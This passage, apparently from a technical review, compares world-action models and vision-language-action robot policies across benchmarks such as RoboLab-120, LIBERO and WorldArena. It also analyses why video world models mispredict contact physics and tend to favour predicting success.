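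DreamZero's results varied widely across the unfamiliar tasks. It made 85.7% progress on taking a hat off a mannequin and 59.2% on shaking hands, but averaged about 31% on the other eight. The tasks were "unseen" only in the robot data. Web video contains plenty of people ironing and shaking hands, and the backbone probably trained on some of it. The test therefore measures how well the model transfers knowledge from people to robots, which is what advocates of the approach hope it can do. It doesn't show whether the model can produce a movement absent from all its training data.

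The same paper reports a second set of tests on Franka arms, with versions of the three models trained on DROID. The tests include 20 tasks whose verbs never appear in DROID. Each model attempted each of these tasks twice, for a total of 40 runs.

| Model | Successes in 40 runs | Success rate | 95% interval | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 9 | 22.5% | 12% to 38% | 49% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 5 | 12.5% | 5% to 26% | 31% |
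| π0.5 | 3 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% | 33% |

The intervals, calculated from the number of runs by Wilson's method, overlap heavily. If DreamZero and π0.5 were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of at least six successes in about one experiment in nine. If DreamZero and GR00T N1.6 were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least four in more than one experiment in three. DreamZero is probably better at these tasks, since it also leads on task progress, but the success rates alone aren't enough to show this. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 22.5% and 12.5% would require about 220 runs per model, or 11 attempts at each task instead of two.

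According to NVIDIA, most published benchmarks in this field have too few runs to tell two policies apart. For example, if a policy succeeds about 90% of the time, NVIDIA says it takes 1,030 runs to measure its success rate to within two percentage points.

Some of the best evidence for DreamZero comes from groups that compared it with their own models. On real robot arms, it beat π0.5 clearly in the VERA and DREAMFREE tests and narrowly in the NAVA-WAM tests. These tests mostly involved familiar kinds of task in a new laboratory, so they are stronger evidence of performance in new places than on new tasks.

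Results on new tasks are worse in simulation. In Simple-WAM's tests, which withheld whole suites of LIBERO tasks, no design did well without video of those tasks. DreamZero's much more varied robot data may explain part of the difference, and so may its scoring, because 39.5% task progress can include many unfinished runs.

### RoboLab-120 and other public rankings

NVIDIA built and hosts RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 household tasks. It tests how well a general policy follows instructions in scenes it did not train on. Its designers evaluated policies trained only on real recordings from DROID. Most entries have ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 runs in total. The table shows the leading systems and some models from earlier sections.

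| System | Type | Parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | language-model agent | not listed | 86.0% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | language-model agent | not listed | 57.1% |
| Lakeside | "LWM" | 5 billion | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | WAM | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
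| DreamZero | WAM | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% |

With 1,200 runs each, two systems in the middle of this table have to differ by about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. BiMind v0.5 and Praxis-1 are therefore close to a tie, and so are π0.5 and DreamZero. The families are mixed throughout the ranking. The gap between AMP1 and all the other systems stands out. In systems of AMP1's type, a general language model directs the robot. AMP1 also uses depth measurements, which most of the others do not.

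The tie between π0.5 and DreamZero is hard to reconcile with DreamZero's results on real robots, where it was usually well ahead. Differences between skills may explain part of this. On tasks that depend on recognising colour, size or kind of object, π0.5 succeeded 23.8% of the time and DreamZero 17.5%, a gap too large to be due to chance. On "procedural" tasks such as stacking and turning objects over, DreamZero led by 26.4% to 21.8%, which could be due to chance. π0.5's backbone was pretrained on images and text, which would be expected to help with recognition, so the mix of tasks in a benchmark can determine which family of models scores higher. The switch from real to simulated images may also hurt one model more than the other.

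NVIDIA reports that policy rankings on RoboLab-120 correlate strongly with those on RoboArena. Researchers at several universities run RoboArena on real Franka arms in the DROID setup and rank policies by Elo scores from head-to-head comparisons. The correlation supports using the simulator to compare policies, but a policy with a 46% success rate in RoboLab would not necessarily finish 46% of its tasks in a real kitchen. NVIDIA also enters its own models on the RoboLab leaderboard, although none is near the top, and has paused submissions while it revises the process.

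Two of the WAMs come from companies better known for image and video generation. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes an open 7-billion-parameter model derived from a backbone trained on images, audio and, above all, video. The company then trained the model on video and actions together and fine-tuned it for one robot. In the company's own tests, the more accurate of two faster versions succeeded on 42.2% of RoboLab runs and a single-step version on 38.3%. The reported error margins are under 0.4 percentage points, much smaller than 1,200 runs would give, so they presumably reflect many repeated evaluations.

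FLUX 3 Action's claims about speed matter more for the comparison with VLAs. Black Forest Labs measures computing time per second of robot motion on an NVIDIA B200. It reports 0.048 seconds for the more accurate version of FLUX 3 Action, 0.015 for the single-step version, 0.032 for π0.5 and 0.150 for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. FLUX 3 Action plans 2.13 seconds of motion at a time and π0.5 plans one second, so the more accurate version needs about 0.10 seconds per decision. The single-step version needs about 0.03 seconds, roughly the same as π0.5, although it still predicts video.

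In September, the company wrote that choosing a VLA meant giving up almost a quarter of successful runs, based on success rates of 28.0% for π0.5 and 36.8% for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. BiMind v0.5, a VLA added to the leaderboard since then, beats both models and FLUX 3 Action.

Praxis-1, from the video-generation company Runway, appeared on September 30, 2026. Runway calls it state of the art and says that learning from large-scale video gives it a head start on a new robot before any fine-tuning. Its leaderboard score of 46.2% is the highest of any system listed as a WAM, which is a narrower claim than state of the art. Praxis-1 needs about 70 gigabytes of memory, while π0.5 can run in little more than eight.

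*Xiaomi Robotics 1* reports an average score of 20.07 on RoboDojo, another robot benchmark, where the previous best was 13.07. It also reports 57.6% on RoboCasa365, where the previous record was 46.6%. Both are the developer's own figures. The top systems in the BEHAVIOR competition were a similar mix to those on RoboLab. The entry built on Cosmos 3 came second, and the system controlled by GPT-6 Astra was close behind it in its developers' own test.

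### What the robots do on the way to success

Success rates say little about how a robot gets there, and on easy benchmarks they barely separate the models. Mai and colleagues therefore recorded how seven policies moved during 2,000 simulated LIBERO runs each, except that LingBot-VA attempted only the long tasks. One of their measures is the change in acceleration-like terms between successive commands:

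Δ²a = a(t) − 2a(t−1) + a(t−2)

Commands of 2, 4 and 6 give 6 − 8 + 2 = 0, because the commands change steadily. Commands of 2, 6 and 4 give 4 − 12 + 2 = −6, because the robot jerks forward and back. The researchers averaged the size of this number over each run. They also measured how much closer the target object ended up to its goal, and how far the robot moved objects it should have left alone.

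| Model | Success | Unsteadiness | Progress of target | Displacement of other objects | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.0% | 0.104 | 0.166 | 0.011 | 956 ms |
| LingBot-VA | 98.0% | 0.093 | 0.199 | 0.157 | 4,701 ms |
| Fast-WAM | 95.3% | 0.098 | 0.127 | 0.212 | 1,418 ms |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.1% | 0.117 | 0.162 | 0.030 | 1,588 ms |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 0.124 | 0.128 | 0.211 | 100 ms |
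| X-VLA | 95.8% | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.220 | 329 ms |
| π0 | 66.9% | 0.199 | 0.074 | 0.225 | 194 ms |

The WAMs moved more smoothly than the VLAs. Cosmos Policy also disturbed other objects about a twentieth as much as π0.5, with nearly the same success rate. In a real kitchen, that could mean knocking over fewer glasses while fetching a mug.

Mai and colleagues argue that predicting the future while acting gives a robot better spatial awareness. Fast-WAM's results fit this argument, because it makes no prediction when it acts and handled objects almost exactly as π0.5 did. VLA-JEPA's results don't fit, because it also predicts the future only in training but was far better than Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA at leaving other objects alone. Mai and colleagues count VLA-JEPA as a WAM, while Zhang and colleagues describe it as a hybrid that adds future prediction to a vision-language backbone.

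The results on RoboTwin 2.0 are harder to trust. π0.5 succeeded only 44.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% in Zhang and colleagues' unaltered tests, and Fast-WAM succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with the 91.8% its developers report. π0.5 failed while hardly moving in 53.0% of all its runs. These runs make up nearly all its failures, which suggests a problem with the checkpoint or its connection to the simulator rather than poor manipulation. Fast-WAM's time of 1,418 milliseconds is also more than seven times its developers' figure, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

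Mai and colleagues examined the models' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A classifier labelled a feature "predictive" if its activity was linked to later states or actions. The predictive share among features of the current view was 17.0% in LingBot-VA, 13.2% in VLA-JEPA, 4.0% in Fast-WAM and 2.7% in Cosmos Policy. It was between 0.3% and 1.2% in the three VLAs.

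The WAMs therefore seem to carry more information about what comes next, but this information is only loosely linked to their behaviour. Cosmos Policy had the smallest predictive share of the four but disturbed other objects least. Mai and colleagues call the evidence associative, not causal, and the feature labels depend on a classifier trained on a hand-checked sample.

### The case for VLAs and more robot data

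Supporters of VLAs want to solve the data shortage described at the start by collecting more data. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, trained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of real recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot. They want a model that can adapt to new tasks and robots with little data and computing time. *Xiaomi Robotics 1* points to early evidence that robot policies become more capable and general as the training data grows. Physical Intelligence also found that data from other rooms and other robots helped π0.5 in unseen homes.

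The results above support this position. π0.5 has the best total on LIBERO-Plus in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and BiMind v0.5 scores higher on RoboLab-120 than every system listed as a WAM. In Ma and colleagues' tests on a Franka arm, with 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 69 of 80 runs, slightly more than either their own WAM or Fast-WAM. It also finished faster on every task, placing a cube in 10.8 seconds, for example, while their WAM took 18.2. LingBot-VA averaged 52.5% success despite its robot pretraining, and succeeded only 10% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block and at arranging dishes.

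VLAs also run faster than WAMs. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 50 actions, while Cosmos Policy took 390 milliseconds for 16. The WAMs were at least 4.8 times slower per decision. FLUX 3 Action's single-step version suggests that this gap may not last, at least on expensive hardware.

Advocates of WAMs reply that the most important measure is how much robot data a given result requires. Cosmos Policy nearly matched π0.5 on altered scenes without any general robot training. DreamZero, trained on 500 hours of robot data, made more than twice as much progress as VLAs trained on the same 500 hours plus thousands more. Needing less data may not matter to a company that can get 20,000 hours, but a university laboratory or the maker of an unusual robot is unlikely to collect that much.

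The reply is stronger as an argument about cost than about what VLAs can learn. No result above shows a WAM doing something that a VLA could not learn from enough varied data. More robot data also helps WAMs, as NVIDIA found with Cosmos 3. Which backbone to start from and how much robot data to collect are therefore separate questions, although the debate often treats them as one.

Some of the strongest recent results also come from combining the approaches. MOTUS pairs Wan2.2 with a separate vision-language model that handles the actions. It scored 85.0% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus when the starting pose changed, far above LingBot-VA and π0.5. VPP2 also adds a vision-language model to a video backbone. Black Forest Labs reports that pairing its fast controller with a reasoning model for planning yields up to 54% more successes per dollar.

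### Controls that are still missing

A fair test of the two families would give them the same robot data, which published comparisons seldom do. Ye and colleagues came close by training VLAs from scratch on DreamZero's 500 hours, but those VLAs made almost no progress, so the test gives little evidence of how the families compare when both work. Repeating it at 2,000 and 10,000 hours would show whether the WAM's lead shrinks as data grows, which is the central disagreement. LingBot-VLA and LingBot-VA would be a useful pair for this because they share several authors and their training used similar amounts of robot data, 20,000 and 16,000 hours.

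The second gap is that experiments on new places and tasks still compare complete models rather than individual design choices. When DreamZero beats π0.5 in an unfamiliar room, the cause could be its video pretraining, its size (14 billion parameters against 3.3 billion), its memory of earlier frames or its training on future prediction. The two *OpenWAM* projects, one by Yu and colleagues and the other by Wang and colleagues, varied one part of a WAM at a time, but mostly in simulation and on tasks close to the training data.

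A model's developers also usually choose the tasks, run the robots and score partial progress. RoboArena and RoboLab-120 reduce that problem, but neither was designed to test tasks absent from a model's pretraining. An outside group could choose new tasks after the models' weights are fixed, hide from the scorers which model is running, and run each model hundreds of times. It could also search each model's web video and robot training data for the test tasks, so that "unseen" means the same thing for a VLA and a WAM.

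## Where the predicted physics goes wrong

When a video generator gets a grasp wrong, the error is usually small and viewers rarely notice it. For example, the arm moves smoothly and the mug rises, but the fingers are a few millimetres from where they need to be, so a robot that copies the movement misses the mug.

### What a pixel loss leaves out

A video model learns by reducing its average error over the whole frame, but the gripper touches the object in only a tiny part of it. Suppose an image is 320 by 240 pixels and the contact area is 20 by 20. A large error of 0.3 on every pixel in the contact area adds 400 × 0.3² = 36 to the total squared error. A barely visible error of 0.02 on each of the other 76,400 pixels adds about 31. Removing a faint flicker from the wall therefore reduces the loss almost as much as getting the grasp right. Most generators compute the loss on compressed latents,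 but the proportions are much the same. This helps to explain why the damaging errors reported in AoE (Zhao et al.) were concentrated at the gripper.

Cameras also don't record force, friction or mass. To hold a mug between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

N = mg / 2μ

where m is the mug's mass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is the coefficient of friction. For an empty 300-gram mug with μ = 0.5, that is 2.9 newtons. With 300 grams of tea inside it is 5.9. A grip of 4 newtons lifts the first mug and drops the second, and if the tea is out of view, a model that has only pictures has to guess which mug it is.

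### Tests of physical understanding

In 2024, a ByteDance-led team trained video diffusion models on simulated clips of balls moving and colliding. The models predicted new clips almost perfectly as long as the speeds and sizes stayed within the training range. Outside that range they failed, even with larger models and more data, and they seemed to copy the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. The *XEWorld* tests on unfamiliar robot bodies suggest a similar failure.

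Later tests used generators trained on real video. According to Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark for world models, the Physics-IQ tests found that how realistic a generated video looks is largely unrelated to whether its physics is right. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores generators on physics, instruction following and general quality. *World-In-World* (2026) has agents use world models in four environments, and its results show that visual quality alone does not guarantee task success.

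*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of how good models' videos look and how useful the models are. It tested 14 models on two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, using 16 automatic measures of video quality. Google's Veo 3.1 scored highest on the physical plausibility of contact, at 0.787 out of 1, but only 0.123 on how closely the arm followed the recorded path. Ctrl-World scored 0.621 on plausibility and 0.477 on path following. Neither measure is enough to determine which model has better physics. A vision-language model awards the plausibility score, and the GigaWorld-1 study found such models unreliable at judging contact. The path scores are hard to compare because Veo receives only an instruction, which many paths could satisfy, while Ctrl-World receives the robot's actions.

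### Visual quality and usefulness

Shang and colleagues averaged their 16 measures into one score and compared it with 70 people's ratings of 3,500 videos. The correlation across models was 0.825, so the score captures what people like. They then tested six of the models as planners, adding a component to turn each model's predictions into actions. The best success rates were 20% on adjusting a bottle and 35% on pressing a bell. The VLA π0.5, trained on real demonstrations of the tasks, reached 77% and 66%.

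The correlation between video score and planning success was only 0.360. If it was calculated from those six models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the low success rates are better evidence of a gap than the correlation. The models did better as sources of training data. A policy trained on 25 generated examples per task from WoW, a robot world model, succeeded 45% of the time on the bottle task and 71% on the bell task.

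*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) repeated the planning test on a real two-armed robot. Four of six models never succeeded at pouring water, and the best succeeded 30% of the time. Success at wiping a table ranged from zero to 50%. The model that wiped best had been mediocre in simulation. Overall, simulated results predicted real ones poorly, though each real score comes from only 10 to 20 runs.

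Policies can still improve by training inside a flawed world model. Jin and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning inside seven world models and then tested them in the ordinary simulator. Training in the best world model raised success at pressing the bell from 43.8% to 75.0%, compared with 87.3% for training in the simulator itself. These are the best scores reached during training, so they overstate every method's performance. On the real robot, policies trained inside two of the models made 25% and 30% progress at lifting a bottle, up from 10% without that training.

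### Carrying out the generated movement

*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) tests generated videos by turning them into robot actions and executing them in simulation. Half of the test uses videos of human hands, with software that tracks the fingers and maps their motion to a gripper. The other half uses videos of a Franka arm, which an inverse dynamics model turns into actions. Each task has 10 starting layouts. The table gives success rates for three tasks that appear in both halves. "Fine-tuned" is a version of Cosmos trained further on 50 real robot recordings per task.

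| Task (success in percent) | Cosmos | Wan2.2 | Veo 3.1 | Wan2.6 | Cosmos, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a button, human hand | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Push a button, robot arm | 10 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Put on a plate, human hand | 15 | 55 | 30 | 70 | – |
| Put on a plate, robot arm | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Put in a drawer, human hand | 10 | 20 | 60 | 80 | – |
| Put in a drawer, robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

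Video models probably generate human hands better than robot arms because web video contains far more hands. Generated robot arms also tend to change shape, so a gripper can appear to reach the mug in a pose the real arm's joints could not produce. Fine-tuning on fifty recordings per task reduced these distortions, but the model still misplaced objects and made unstable grasps.

In videos of human hands doing the plate task, most failures came between touching the object and lifting it. The hands in Wan2.6's videos made contact every time but lifted the object in only 75% of runs. In one clip, the object rises though the fingers only touch it. The same videos scored close to the maximum on PAI-Bench, which rates how plausible a video looks.

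The translation from video to action explains few of these failures. Actions recovered from real videos of successful runs worked 97.1% of the time for hands and 95.7% for robots. But an inverse model that works on real videos may still give wrong actions for strange ones. *KineBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the inverse model with a geometric method, which estimates depth in each frame and fits the gripper's known 3D shape to the image to find its position and orientation. On tasks absent from the inverse model's training, the inverse model was off by around ten centimetres and the geometric method by 1.5 to 3.

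Liu and colleagues tested the models on 20 simulated tasks. On familiar tasks, Wan2.2-5B trained on the benchmark's own data succeeded 56.3% of the time, compared with 14.1% for Wan2.6 without such training. New objects and backgrounds lowered Wan2.2-5B's success rate by only 2.5 points on average, though on a harder box-opening task it fell from 60% to 30%. On related but unseen tasks, Wan2.2-5B succeeded only 11.9% of the time.

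Success also dropped sharply on contact-heavy tasks, such as stacking cubes, which Liu and colleagues attribute to poor modelling of friction and collisions. Their measuring method could account for some of the drop, because a measurement error of two centimetres is enough to knock over a stack even if the video was perfect. *KineBench* is better at exposing large errors, such as a gripper that vanishes, than at detecting errors of a few millimetres.

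### Whether the model obeys the action

A model used as a simulator has to predict the results of bad actions as well as good ones. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on more than 18,000 cases in three simulators. One test altered successful cube-stacking commands by increasing amounts. In the simulator, the stack failed once the change reached 0.05. LingBot-VA, running as a simulator, kept predicting success until 0.374, and Cosmos 3 Nano until 1.78, about 36 times the true threshold.

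Another test used scenes in which the robot never makes valid contact, to check whether the models left the object still. They did so 75.0% of the time on average with an extra object on the table as a distraction, and 54.5% of the time when the arm passed close to the object. In the hardest cases, the scene looked like a grasp but the commands could not produce one, for instance because the fingers never closed, and the object stayed still only 38.6% of the time. The models rarely made the opposite mistake of missing a real contact.

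When contact did occur, the models often produced the wrong kind of motion. A vision-language model, whose accuracy people had checked, sorted each clip into one of eight interactions, such as pushing, pulling or knocking over. The clips showed the correct interaction between 17.7% and 21.8% of the time, not far above the 12.5% that random labels would give. Almost none showed a convincing shake. Newer models do better but have not solved the problem. *PrimeSim* (2026) scored 37.1% on this test in LIBERO, where the best of the six earlier models had reached 25.0%.

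These errors carried over to policies trained on the models' output. Co and colleagues used three of the models to generate training data for one RoboTwin task. The three resulting policies succeeded 78% to 86% of the time on standard movements. On unfamiliar movements, the policy trained with Ctrl-World's data succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the one trained with Cosmos 3 Nano's data, which matches the models' ranking on fidelity.

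All of this took place in simulators, which only approximate contact physics. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with real-world outcomes. Its 335 recorded runs, most about two minutes long, use two kinds of robot and human hands. The tasks include picking fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer, so they cover rigid and soft objects, liquids, and hinged or sliding parts. About 40% of the individual attempts in the human-operated runs fail, and 60 runs come from a policy and include its hesitations and corrections. A model receives the first image and all the recorded commands, and the benchmark compares the video it generates with the real one.

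Duan and colleagues tested seven models. Some reproduced the arm's motion accurately but got the outcome wrong. For example, a real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the predicted one picked it up. Good short predictions did not reliably lead to good long ones.

### Why the errors favour success

Operators who record demonstrations for imitation learning usually discard the failed ones, so most robot data shows successful attempts. Suppose that in 95 of 100 training clips a gripper closes around a mug and lifts it, and in the other five it closes a centimetre too far to one side and the mug tips over. A model that cannot detect that one-centimetre difference fits the data best by predicting a lift 95% of the time, whatever command it receives. Shang and colleagues found this bias toward success in Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, where policies had higher success rates than in the real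 simulator.

*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly pretrained models handle failed contact. It tracked points on objects through 16 predicted frames and compared them with the simulator's true positions. A baseline that repeats the first frame was off by 9.38 pixels on average. The best of five pretrained models was off by 8.40, and two did worse than the baseline. The Cosmos 3 models predicted gripper motion much better, so they had learned how the robot moves but not what it does to the object.

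The researchers shifted, rotated or mistimed successful simulated grasps to supply the missing experience. The resulting 62,125 trajectories cover 96 objects, and 13,577 of the trajectories involve failures. Each trajectory includes the exact position of every object. The researchers then trained existing models further on a selection in which nearly half the clips came from failures.

The full method, WorldReforge, adds two losses. The first averages the error over only the object and contact area. In the earlier example, the bad patch contributes 36 / 76,800, or about 0.0005, to a whole-frame average, but 0.09 to an average over the patch, which is 192 times as much. The second loss makes the model's internal features follow the same physical point on an object from frame to frame.

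| Cosmos 3 Nano (average error in pixels) | All objects | Objects absent from training | Clips with failures | Other clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9.07 | 9.86 | 9.44 | 8.67 |
| Extra data only | 6.81 | 6.67 | 7.82 | 5.73 |
| Extra data and both losses | 6.51 | 6.41 | 7.48 | 5.47 |

The error fell by 28.2% overall and by 35.0% on unfamiliar objects. Most of the gain came from the data, since the two losses account for only 0.30 pixels of the 2.56-pixel improvement. The gain was larger on clips without failures (37%) than on clips with them (21%), which suggests that part of it came from adapting to the simulator rather than from learning about failure.

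A better test of failure data kept the amount of training fixed and replaced half of the successful clips with failed grasps in which the fingers had closed. This cut the average error by 8%, from 7.70 to 7.06 pixels, and the error on that kind of failure by 18%. The model trained only on successes was still best at predicting that a held object stays in the hand, so the two kinds of data complement each other.

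The method also made the model more responsive to its commands. For pairs of clips that start identically and then receive different actions, the error in the predicted difference fell by 43.3%. Before the extra training, the model did worse on this measure than the frozen picture.

WorldReforge reduced LingBot-VA's object error by about a quarter, but DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, even though its gripper predictions improved. On real video, the retrained Cosmos 3 Nano matched the recorded frames more closely, by 1.04 decibels on DROID and 0.68 on 300 real failures. These scores compare whole images, so they don't show whether the model predicted the objects' motion correctly. Nobody used the model to control a robot.

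### Which remedies have worked on real robots

Feeding real camera images back to the model is the proposed remedy with the most real-robot evidence, since DreamZero, LingBot-VA and VERA all rely on it. But it can't undo a movement the robot has already made, and there are no real images to feed back when the model replaces the real world, as in policy testing and simulated practice.

The evidence for action-grounded losses such as VITA comes only from simulation. WorldReforge's physical supervision has been limited to simulated training and recorded real video.

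Touch sensors can measure quantities that cameras miss. Jin and colleagues added them to Fast-WAM on a real robot, and average success on two tasks rose from 17.5% to 37.5%. Most of the gain came from picking up a chip, where success rose from 15% to 45%. The percentages imply at least 20 runs per condition. With exactly 20, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 12 if touch made no difference. Jin and colleagues call touch "indispensable" for such tasks, but that is too strong for a result of this size, particularly as the robot sometimes succeeded without it.

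Predicting touch is harder than sensing it. Jin and colleagues extended three video models to predict touch-sensor readings and tested them in simulation. The version based on Wan2.2 inserted an HDMI plug in every attempt but never lifted a bottle, while a small policy without a world model lifted the bottle 80% of the time. As with video, more accurate-looking predictions did not always improve control. Genie Envisioner predicted touch images that were closer to the real ones than Vidar's, but it never inserted the plug, while Vidar inserted it 70% of the time.

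### What a confident mistake costs

A generated video looks as certain when it is wrong as when it is right. For example, a clip of a mug rising after a failed grasp is as sharp as a clip of a successful grasp. Generating several clips from the same start would expose some errors, but not a bias towards success, because the clips would all tend to make the same mistake.

A planner can make these errors more harmful by searching for actions that the model predicts will succeed. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate grasps would work. The model correctly predicts success for all 10, but it also predicts success for 61% of the other 90, which is roughly how often the models failed the false-contact test. The planner then has 65 promising grasps to choose from, and only 10 of them work. Its chance of success is 15%, only slightly better than the 10% it would get by picking at random from all 100.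 Co and colleagues designed the false-contact cases to fool the models, so predictions for ordinary grasps should be more accurate.

A robot that mishandles a mug can usually try again. Mistakes are more serious when it is pouring hot water or handing a knife to a person, and a policy tested in a simulator that overestimates success may reach that situation without anyone knowing how often it fails. *KineWorld* (2026), which concentrates training on the parts of the image that the robot's motion affects, warns that errors in contact or camera calibration can produce "plausible but unsafe outcomes". None of the benchmarks above measures harm. Dropping an object and crushing it both count as failures, and a model trained only on images cannot directly predict the force that distinguishes them. Force and speed limits in the arm's own controller do not depend on the predicted video, so they still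 work when the prediction is wrong.
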